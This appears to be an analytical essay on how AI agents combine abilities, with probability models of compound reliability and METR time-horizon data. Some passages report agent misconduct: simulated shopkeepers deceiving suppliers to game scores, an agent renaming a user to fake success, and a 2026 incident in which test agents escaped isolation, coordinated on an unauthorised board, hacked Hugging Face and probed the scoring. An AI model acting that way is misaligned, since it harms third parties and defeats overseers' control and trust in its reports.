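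This dependence on the boundary makes assembled agents sensitive to small changes in prompts, memory formats or stopping rules. A minor repair to the scaffold can also suddenly reveal an ability the model already had. Parts that developers train together should fit better, since training penalises a mismatch wherever it lowers the score. The premature submissions in *AutoLab* are an example of such a mismatch. But parts don't always need to be trained together, since MAP improved GPT-4 considerably using only prompts and a search procedure.

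*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that the boundary between model and scaffold will weaken as developers train models on sequences of tool calls. The model can then learn to choose tools, update notes and recover from errors without relying on rules in the software. The scaffold may remain, but it would control fewer of these steps.

### How an agent might grow out of reflexes

*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, an essay on how agency could emerge in training, describes a hypothetical network that learns to play platform games. At first it has only reflexes, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. Then the designers let the rules vary from level to level. If only the height of a jump changes, the network can learn a fixed adjustment. If abilities also combine, so that jumping sometimes fires a weapon, it needs new reflexes for each combination. Ten abilities can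 form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so memorising them all soon becomes impractical.

The network therefore has to work out new reflexes during play, and for that it needs an internal standard of success, which acts as a goal. It loses lives when it tries dangerous combinations, so it does better if it first tests them in an internal model of the game. Once this model also represents the immediate surroundings, the network can use it to plan. Planning handles new situations better than reflexes do, so training gives planning more and more influence over behaviour.

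In this story, goals, prediction and planning arrive in sequence because each solves a problem left by the one before, so a developer would not have to build or join them. But the essay calls itself highly speculative and probably wrong in much of its detail, and it reports no experiment. It also gives no reason to expect that an agent with some of the abilities will have them all. Timekeeping, for example, varied greatly between agents of similar skill.

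### Why long tasks are hard to train on

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model and scores each run only at the end. In 30 days, the copies would produce about 8.6 million scores if each task took five minutes, but only 1,000 if each took a month. Adding copies to the month-long tasks would produce more scores, but each round of acting and learning would still take a month, so the model could complete only about 12 rounds a year.

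Each score also gives little information about what to change. If the shop made $200 in a month with 3,000 actions, crediting every action equally would reward the foolish discounts along with the good purchases. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Some newer methods in the survey by Chen and colleagues assign credit to segments of a run, and others compare related runs to find where they diverged.

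Scoring every step gives the model more to learn from, but someone has to provide the scores. In one well-known mathematics project, people made 800,000 judgments of individual steps. Doing the same for each kind of office work would be far too expensive, so most later research tries to produce the scores automatically.

Suitable examples are also scarce. Written records contain many finished plans and solutions, which is why models know so much about how people work. They contain much less about the results of a particular agent's own actions. A model can learn from text how shops usually reorder stock, but not how a supplier will respond to the model's own confusing emails. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, varied data from realistic environments are expensive to collect, which helps explain why more fully integrated agents are not yet as widespread as models with scaffolds.

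Developers can get around part of the shortage. They can simulate a year of running a shop in less than a year, and training on shorter tasks sometimes carries over to longer ones. The shortage is hardest to get around when results are difficult to simulate realistically and slow to appear in the real world, as with customer loyalty.

Training on whole tasks can also damage abilities that the score doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which reinforcement learning for web search made a model worse at following instructions. A model may also learn to exploit gaps in the scoring, like the simulated shopkeepers that increased their balance by deceiving suppliers. A developer can often find and replace the faulty part of a scaffold, but a fault learned in training is harder to isolate because it is in the weights along with everything else.

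### Teams of agents

Teams divide the abilities among several agents, each with its own instructions and context. For the office party, one agent could find a supplier, another could track the delivery and a third could check the order against the guest's allergy. A team of existing models needs no new training, so developers can set one up about as quickly as they can build a scaffold. Chen and colleagues collected 584 papers on running agents, and 338 of them are about coordinating several agents or sub-agents.

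Specialisation seems to matter more than the number of agents. On three-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles, MAP's specialised calls did much better than several copies of GPT-4 that worked on the same problem and debated their answers. Chen and colleagues report a similar result for monitors that watch other agents for misconduct. With equal computing power, a group of three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of one monitor.

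Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that a team can have agency that its members lack. They say a system has "functional agency" if it meets three conditions: it chooses actions that serve an objective, using information from its surroundings; it represents how actions relate to outcomes; and when that relation changes, it adapts in a way that maintains or improves its results. A thermostat meets the first condition in a simple way but not the other two. The researchers rate a language model by itself as limited on the second condition, because it has learned associations between prompts and responses rather than the effects of its own actions.

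A shop run by several simple agents could overcome this limit. One agent varies the price of cola, another records the sales, and another compares the records and recommends a price. None of them needs to know how price affects sales, but together they find out and adjust when customers' habits change.

This example makes the argument plausible, but part of the team's understanding came from the shop's designer, who decided to vary the price and compare the sales. Miehling and colleagues also count exchanges with human users among the sources of a system's agency, so some of that agency may come from the users. They argue from research in other fields and do not measure how much agency a team gains.

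Teams of agents often fail when one agent hands work to another. An agent asked to order milk may be told the budget and the deadline but not about an allergy. Handoffs can also spread false reports. In a simulated workplace that Miehling and colleagues mention, an agent could not find the user it needed, so it renamed another user to match. A colleague who relied on its report would have continued with the wrong person.

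Team members built on the same model may also be too similar. Chen and colleagues describe this problem mathematically. In their account, what the agents learned in general training outweighs the brief descriptions of their roles, so they behave almost identically even when their roles differ. Anthropic's manager and shopkeeper agents may be an example.

### Does real agency have to be inside the model?

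Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) argue in *Critique of Agent Model* that scaffolds and workflows cannot produce genuine agency. They call a system "agentic" if engineered workflows supply its competence, and "agentive" if five structures are internal to it: goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They think agentic systems suit prescribed tasks, but only agentive ones could act with true autonomy in the open world.

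*Critique of Agent Model* proposes an agent that breaks large goals into smaller ones, develops its identity, learns to regulate its own thinking, and keeps learning. A passage that Downes (2026) quotes on his website describes an agent that updates its weights from real experience and trains on imagined episodes. In a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, the submitter concludes that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves". Yet the proposed agent simulates the future with a separately trained world model, so even this design does not require all the internal parts to develop together.

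Others define agency by what the complete system does. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that a language model without memory is not an agent, because it does not pursue goals from one interaction to the next. But the paper treats the model as the source of reasoning within a larger architecture, and that whole architecture can be an agent. This also fits Ferreira's view that agency lies in how the parts are organised, whichever part holds the memory or the goal.

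Part of this dispute is about words. Both sides could agree that the shop's software and model together pursue a profit, but that the model alone does not. They also agree that following fixed instructions is not enough for agency. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* excludes a robot that follows a predefined path, because the robot does not generate its course of action as it goes.

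A forecaster mainly needs to know whether parts added outside a model can keep making up for what it lacks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) claims that for long tasks and leading models of similar ability, the choice of scaffold affects results more than the choice of model. It proposes testing this by running several models in several scaffolds and comparing the two effects. Suppose model A completes 40% of tasks in a plain scaffold and 60% in a better one, while model B completes 45% and 65%. The better scaffold then adds 20 percentage points, and switching from model A to model B adds five.

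Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's experiment with timed work used this design on a small scale, and the model mattered far more than the scaffold. That result covers one ability and two models, so it doesn't refute the general claim, but it does suggest that the scaffold's importance differs between abilities. For example, a scaffold can easily store a promise to a customer, but making a model stop on time is harder.

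### How long actual mergers took

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used websites by clicking and typing. In February it released deep research, which searched many sources and wrote reports. Operator was poor at long analysis, and deep research could not fill in a form or log in to a site. In July, between five and six months after releasing them separately, OpenAI combined them in ChatGPT agent, which gave one model a visual browser, a text browser and a command line.

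AI companies combined quick conversation and lengthy reasoning in two ways. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, alongside its faster chat models. About five months later, in February 2025, Anthropic offered both modes in a single model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI combined them in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, about 11 months after o1-preview. Users saw one product, but at launch GPT-5 used a router, a program that sent each request to either a fast model or a separate reasoning model.

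These intervals probably make joining abilities look easier than it is. Release dates don't show when work on a merger began, and companies seldom announce the mergers that fail. The abilities were also similar, since Operator and deep research both worked through the web. None of these mergers added an ability that has to be sustained for weeks, such as keeping track of what a shop has promised its customers.

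## The arithmetic of a composite ability

A month of shopkeeping might need five abilities: tracking time, remembering promises, keeping to the goal, planning and replanning. Suppose that each works on a given job with probability p, that the job fails if any one of them fails, and that the failures are independent of one another. The agent then completes the job with probability

P = p^5

At p = 0.8 this is 0.33, at 0.95 it is 0.77, and at 0.99 it is 0.95. An agent that gets each part right four times out of five fails about two jobs out of three.

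### Steady parts and a sudden whole

Suppose developers improve all five abilities at the same steady pace:

| Each ability | Whole job |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

The parts improve by ten percentage points from each row to the next, but the whole improves by about five points at the start and 41 at the end. Someone who watches only completed jobs would see years of near-total failure and then rapid improvement, even though there was no breakthrough.

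If the abilities differ, P is the product of the five probabilities and cannot exceed the lowest of them. With four abilities at 0.99 and one at 0.5, the agent completes 48% of jobs. Perfecting the four strong abilities would raise this only to 50%, while raising the weak one to 0.99 would bring it to 95%. The average of the five scores, 0.89, is a poor predictor of how many jobs the agent will complete.

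Economists know this model from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), which describes production where a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the product. The name refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, output rises steeply with skill, and highly skilled workers end up working with one another. Suppose two firms each need two workers, and the four available workers do their tasks correctly with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Pairing workers of equal skill gives an average of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 good products per round, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90.

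The same reasoning applies to the parts of an agent. Raising one ability from 0.5 to 0.99 adds 47 percentage points to the composite if the other four are at 0.99, but only three if they are at 0.5. A good memory therefore helped the weak agents of 2023 very little, but the same memory could help a later agent a great deal.

### The missing gear

An old argument for sudden progress in AI relies on this effect. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on a personal wiki, describes a final piece that is small but still causes a jump because the rest of the machine is already there. It contrasts this with a "secret sauce", a large conceptual breakthrough late in development. In the product model, an agent with four abilities at 0.99 and one at 0.05 completes about 5% of jobs, and a modest repair to the last ability could raise that to 95%.

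The page collects evidence from human intelligence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued that the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann must have been built much like a typical professor's, so a few small changes in design may make a large difference to ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the example of feral children, who are badly impaired because they lack the part of human intelligence that comes from culture, even though that part may be simple.

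Yudkowsky also noted a limit to the metaphor. Evolution cannot have completed the human mind by adding a gear that the others already depended on, because every ancestor had to survive without it. AI companies are in a similar position because they have to sell each model before the next is ready. They design their products to work around whatever the current model lacks, usually by having a person supervise the model.

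AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines several arguments for such jumps and finds none convincing, though it treats the question as open. The research group measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals, and had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years across all technologies. Two of the arguments the paper reviews are close to the "missing gear" idea, though it doesn't use that phrase.

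One argument for sudden progress is that AI skills are uneven. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to go everywhere, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might suddenly improve when such cars arrive. AI Impacts replies that new technology seldom has to replace a person all at once. Drivers used computers for navigation long before computers could drive. But some strengths are hard to use this way, since a driver can't use a computer's fast reactions while still steering.

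The other concerns payoff thresholds, where a small technical gain makes a product far more valuable. If guns became a hundred times more useful at a bullet speed of 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed. The new gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so its value for money need not jump. *Missing gear for intelligence* asks whether this reply assumes that everyone knows in advance where the threshold is. People probably don't know this for agents, because there is no agreed list of the parts. A cheap repair could then cause a large jump in value for money.

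### Many small pieces or a few large ones

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a related question on a blog in 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as farming and industry did. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this kind of development as many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades or centuries, with each new technology helping with the next. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights, so a few discoveries could greatly advance a single project.

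Language models partly support both views. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, which resembles Hanson's view. Both models rely on the transformer, a simple idea that worked extremely well with more computing power, which is closer to Yudkowsky's. One participant in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, also found evidence for each side. He or she argued that developers mostly retrain their systems and reuse little of the old ones, as Yudkowsky would have guessed, but that the leading systems learned heavily from human work, as Hanson would have guessed. The point in Hanson's favor looks less secure now that developers also train agents by reinforcement learning on whole tasks.

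The pieces in this debate are discoveries, not the component abilities of an agent. One discovery can improve all five abilities, and a hundred small engineering fixes may all improve memory. The product model produces a late surge in either case, so a sudden rise in completed jobs would be poor evidence that Yudkowsky was right about large insights. Nor would progress through a hundred small fixes be good evidence that the result will arrive slowly.

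### Errors over many steps

Long jobs multiply probabilities a second time, once for each step. If every step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and no error can be undone, a run of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. The number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% reliability per step, half of all runs fail within about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes about 693 steps for half to fail. A gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer, which is why *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* warns that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

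The two multiplications can be combined. If each step needs all five abilities and each ability works 99.9% of the time, a step succeeds 99.5% of the time, and half of runs fail by about 139 steps. If one of the five abilities works only 99% of the time, half of runs fail by about 49 steps. When error rates are this low, they nearly add up, so the weak ability causes about 70% of the failures.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models did much better when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them than when they had to do both. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without reasoning first, had made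 a mistake in more than half of its runs.

With constant reliability, that would mean about 95.5% per turn, well below its nearly perfect start. Reliability fell as the run went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes, so the formula's assumption of a constant p doesn't hold. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by only a tenth of a percentage point with each step, half of runs fail by step 29, compared with step 69 at a constant 1%.

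Reasoning models did not show this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of nothing but wrong answers as after a correct one. The researchers also looked for the most additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Reliability per step that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
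| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

The last column applies the formula above with s = 0.8. Models whose limits differ by a factor of 18 are less than a fifth of a percentage point apart in this column. The conversion is rough because a model could add the numbers in groups instead of one by one. Sinha and colleagues also caution that success on such a simple task is necessary for long real work but doesn't guarantee it.

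The effect of one error also depends on the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and found that success declined roughly geometrically with length, as p^n predicts. Three kinds of task fed the model a stream of steps, and every model's success fell fastest on the one in which a single wrong edit spoils everything after it. The structure of the task mattered almost as much as the choice of model.

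### The half-life of an agent

Tasks in a real shop don't divide neatly into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the time a skilled human would need. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each human minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If h is the task length at which half of runs succeed, the success rate on a task of length t is

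S = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. High reliability requires much shorter tasks. With a half-life of eight hours, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.6 hours, 90% on tasks of 73 minutes, and 99% on tasks of seven minutes.

Ord used this to estimate how much later agents reach higher reliability. If half-lives double every seven months, agents reach any given task length at 80% reliability about a year after they reach it at 50%. For 90% the delay is about two years, for 99% about four, and for 99.9% about six. Faster doubling shortens the delays in proportion.

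Ord showed that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, which has one more adjustable number. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. But there were signs that the risk of failure isn't constant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant risk implies a factor of about three. Human success rates also fell more slowly than a constant risk predicts. Humans succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

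Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted a curve in which the risk of failure can change during a task:

S = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's curve. A k below 1 means that the risk falls as the task goes on, and a k above 1 means that it rises. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. These values lead to very different expectations for agents with the same 50% horizon:

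| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower k means better performance on long tasks and worse performance on short ones. Ord accepted this result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and dropped the assumption of constant risk. He also warned that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, yet on Hamilton's, the tasks agents can do with 99% reliability are only a twentieth as long as on METR's. These data therefore don't show how close agents are to that level of reliability.

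The risk may only appear to fall. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours, each with a constant risk. The agent then succeeds on 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, 45% success at four hours would mean 20% at eight. The risk seems to fall only because most successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length cannot rule it out.

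Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk changes during the task. In Zhao's model, if the risk is constant within each task, an agent should succeed on both of two runs exactly as often as it succeeds on a single run of a task twice as long. Double successes should be rarer if the risk falls and more common if it rises. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model in METR's data. In the older of METR's two releases, five leading models had more double successes than they would under a constant risk. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

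These conclusions require assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. If long tasks are harder per minute, the pattern may reflect the choice of tasks and not anything that happens during a run. Zhao proposes stopping the same task at several lengths and running each version repeatedly, which would show whether agents become more likely to fail as they go on.

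### What recovery does to the formula

Suppose an agent makes an error on a fraction e of its steps and fully repairs a fraction r of those errors. Only the unrepaired ones end the run, so the effective failure rate per step is e × (1 − r), and half of runs fail by about

0.69 / (e × (1 − r))

steps. With 1% errors and no recovery, this is 69 steps. If the agent repairs nine errors out of ten, it is about 690, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors. A repair rate of 30%, roughly how often the best method in the knowledge-graph experiments recovered from its first error, would give only about 99.

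Some errors can't be undone, such as a payment to a fraudulent supplier. If these make up a tenth of all errors, even perfect recovery from the rest makes the run at most ten times longer. Repairs also take extra steps, during which the agent can make more errors. Improving r is therefore most valuable in work where errors are easy to undo, such as programming.

### How long until all the parts arrive?

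Similar arithmetic applies to dates. Suppose each of the five abilities has an exponentially distributed waiting time that averages two years, which means that its chance of arriving next month is the same however long developers have already waited. The date for the whole set depends on how the waits are related:

| How the abilities arrive | Average wait for all five | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
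|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 2 years | 92% | 99% |
| Independently and in parallel | 4.6 years | 65% | 97% |
| One after another | 10 years | 11% | 56% |

The 4.6 years come from adding up the gaps. With five abilities outstanding, the first arrives after 2/5 of a year on average. The next four take another 2/4, 2/3, 2/2 and 2/1 years, so the last ability alone accounts for two of the 4.6. In general, for n abilities with an average wait of m years, the total is

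m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

With ten abilities instead of five, the wait rises only from 4.6 to 5.9 years if developers work on them in parallel, but it doubles from 10 to 20 years if they work on them one at a time. Whether developers can work on the parts at the same time therefore matters more than how many parts there are. If four abilities average two years and the fifth averages ten, the wait for all five in parallel is about 10.9 years, nearly all of it due to the slow one.

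Real waits probably fall between the first two rows of the table. Several abilities may arrive close together because the same models, chips and training methods improve them at once, but abilities that depend on others tend to arrive later. The exponential assumption is also crude, since a year of research usually brings developers closer to an answer.

The parts must then work together, which adds a term:

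total wait = wait for the last ability + time for integration

If integration takes a year and can begin only when every part exists, the total time in the parallel case rises from 4.6 to 5.6 years. Developers can shorten this by joining the early parts while they wait for the late ones. Integration can also lower reliability. Five abilities have 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. If a job requires every pair to exchange information correctly, and each pair does so 95% of the time, all ten succeed in 60% of jobs. An agent whose five abilities each work 99% of the time would then complete 57% of its jobs, compared with 95% if every exchange succeeded.

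### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best an even chance at each, which comes to about 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Even chances at the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets had him at 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, uses this case to explain the error Yudkowsky calls by that name. The error is to divide an outcome into stages, give each a moderate probability and trust the small product.

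Multiplication itself is not at fault. For five abilities A to E, the probability that all arrive by a certain date is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

and the error lies in putting unconditional guesses into the later places. If five abilities each have an even chance and are independent, the chance of all five is 3%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that whatever produces one produces all of them, it is 50%. Suppose the chances are 50% for the first ability and then, as each success shows that the methods work, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%. The result is 23%.

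People are also reluctant to use probabilities near 100%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* notes that slightly low estimates for many parts combine into a huge underestimate of the whole. If ten parts each have a true probability of 0.95 and a cautious forecaster gives each 0.85, the product falls from about 60% to 20%. The forecaster can make the product as low as they like by listing more parts. Some of those parts may not be necessary, since a notes file can do much of what a memory in the weights would do.

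Yudkowsky recommends against the method altogether. That seems too strict for agents, because a forecaster has to think about the parts to notice that one is lagging. A useful check is to imagine the world after the first four abilities have arrived. It would probably have better models, more money for agents and many engineers working on the fifth.

The opposite error is to leave out an ability that the job needs. Suppose a forecaster lists four abilities and correctly gives each a conditional probability of 90%, for a combined probability of 66%. If the forecaster forgot a fifth ability that has a 50% chance given the other four, the true probability is 33%. This is a real risk because most published lists of the parts of agency don't include a sense of time or a stable identity. Forecasters can also be too optimistic about having several ways to supply a missing ability. If there are five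 ways and each has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67% if they are independent, but only 20% if they all depend on solving the same problem.

### When one ability can make up for another

The product model assumes that nothing can replace a failed part. Kremer's theory similarly assumes that a firm cannot replace one skilled worker with several unskilled ones, as the encyclopedia article *O-Ring Theory* explains. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, the economist Garett Jones adds a second kind of work to the model, "Foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent worker.

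Agents do both kinds of work. Suppose the shop agent remembers its promises half the time, but a separate log catches 90% of the ones it forgets. Memory then works with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. If the other four abilities are at 0.99, the agent's success rate rises from 48% to 91%, even though the model's own memory hasn't improved. This works only if the log and the model fail on different promises. If the model has to remember to write in the log, the log may miss the same promises the model forgets.

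Repeated attempts can also compensate for imperfect abilities. An agent with five abilities at 0.8 has a 33% chance of succeeding on one attempt, but a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. This only helps if the owner can reliably recognise the successful attempt and discard the others. Programmers can often do both, but a shop can't take back three contradictory emails it has already sent to a customer.

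Separate test scores can mislead even when no ability replaces another. Suppose half of all jobs are easy and half are hard, and each of the five abilities always works on easy jobs but works 60% of the time on hard ones. Each ability scores 0.8 on average, so the product model predicts that the agent will complete 33% of jobs. The agent actually completes 54%, because the failures cluster in the hard jobs.

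When an agent lacks an ability, a person most often fills in. An agent that can't keep track of its promises is still useful if an employee tracks them, so its commercial value can grow for years before it can run a shop alone. When the last missing ability becomes reliable, the number of jobs the agent finishes without help may jump, while the value of its work rises only by what the employee's help used to cost.

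## How fast whole agents improved from 2023 to 2026

AutoGPT appeared in the spring of 2023, within weeks of GPT-4. Its early version came with a sample agent whose goal was to run businesses and increase the user's net worth. BabyAGI, a shorter program from the same spring, kept a to-do list and prompted a language model to add and reorder tasks after each result. Both were supposed to finish a job unattended once the user typed in a goal. But they kept getting stuck or drifting from the goal, and people mostly went back to prompting the model themselves.

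Later measurements help explain why they stalled. When METR ran GPT-4 in its own scaffold, the agent's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes. On METR's curve with β = 1, an agent with that horizon completes an hour-long task about one time in 18, and starting a business takes months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that even two years later, agents could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. They often had more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step.

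A better loop would probably not have closed a gap that wide. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved its tests from one software framework to another and ran five models in both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. No horizon changed by much more than a third, and some of that was noise, while Opus 4.5's horizon was at least 30 times GPT-4o's in both frameworks. The two frameworks were fairly similar, however, so the comparison doesn't show what a much more elaborate scaffold would add.

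### METR's series

The horizons below are for 50% success:

| Model | Date | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
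| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 release, Time Horizon 1.1. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Even allowing for that, the horizon grew about 200-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran Anthropic's first shop for a month, had a horizon of one hour.

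The pace depends on which years and which tasks go into the estimate. Time Horizon 1.1 enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and METR calculated the doubling time on both versions:

| Period | Older suite | Newer suite | Yearly growth on newer suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

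The first row is nearly the same for both because METR did not retest the models from before 2023. The trend in the second row is steeper with the new tasks because they lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days.

Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. From there, the three rates on the newer suite imply horizons of about 19, 37 and 93 hours a year later. The pace was hard to judge even for people close to the work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in mid-January 2026, shortly before Opus 4.6 came out. She predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles.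 By early March, she considered that forecast much too conservative.

### The gap between half the time and four times out of five

An owner who leaves an agent to run a shop needs it to succeed far more than half the time. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5's time horizon on METR's older suite was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. For o3, the horizons were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by about half and the 80% horizon by only a quarter.

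One reply cited the 25 minutes as strong evidence against the scenario *AI 2027*, whose curve reached four hours at 80% by the end of 2025. No model reached four hours that year, but Naam, a critic of the measure, puts Claude Mythos Preview there in early 2026, so the curve was only slightly early.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few broken ones. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. This is an extrapolation of their growth rate and gives no estimate of their length.

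### Where the measurement runs out

To place a model on its scale, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so little remained to set an upper limit. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

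The doubling time holds up better than the horizons themselves. If METR's human times are all wrong by the same factor c, every horizon is wrong by c as well, but the ratio between any two horizons stays the same:

(c × h₂) / (c × h₁) = h₂ / h₁

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human task times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people. This possible bias remains untested, and it would make the error grow with task length and change the doubling time.

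On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, which used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from the news site The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Because this account is second-hand and the tasks have changed, the new figure does not directly extend the table above, but it does suggest that growth had not slowed by late 2026.

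The models did badly on the update's tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

### Persistence outside the suite

An accident in July 2026 provided some of the clearest evidence that agents can persist and coordinate. OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them, not to steal the answers.

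METR's ordinary tasks contain nothing like this attack, since they involve no other agents. The agents shared information and kept a joint effort going for about three days without a person to organise it. But this doesn't show that any one agent pursued a goal for that long, because a newcomer could read the board and continue the others' work, and the agents averaged fewer than 60 messages each. The incident is therefore better evidence of coordination than of individual endurance, and it is poor evidence that agents keep to the goals people give them.

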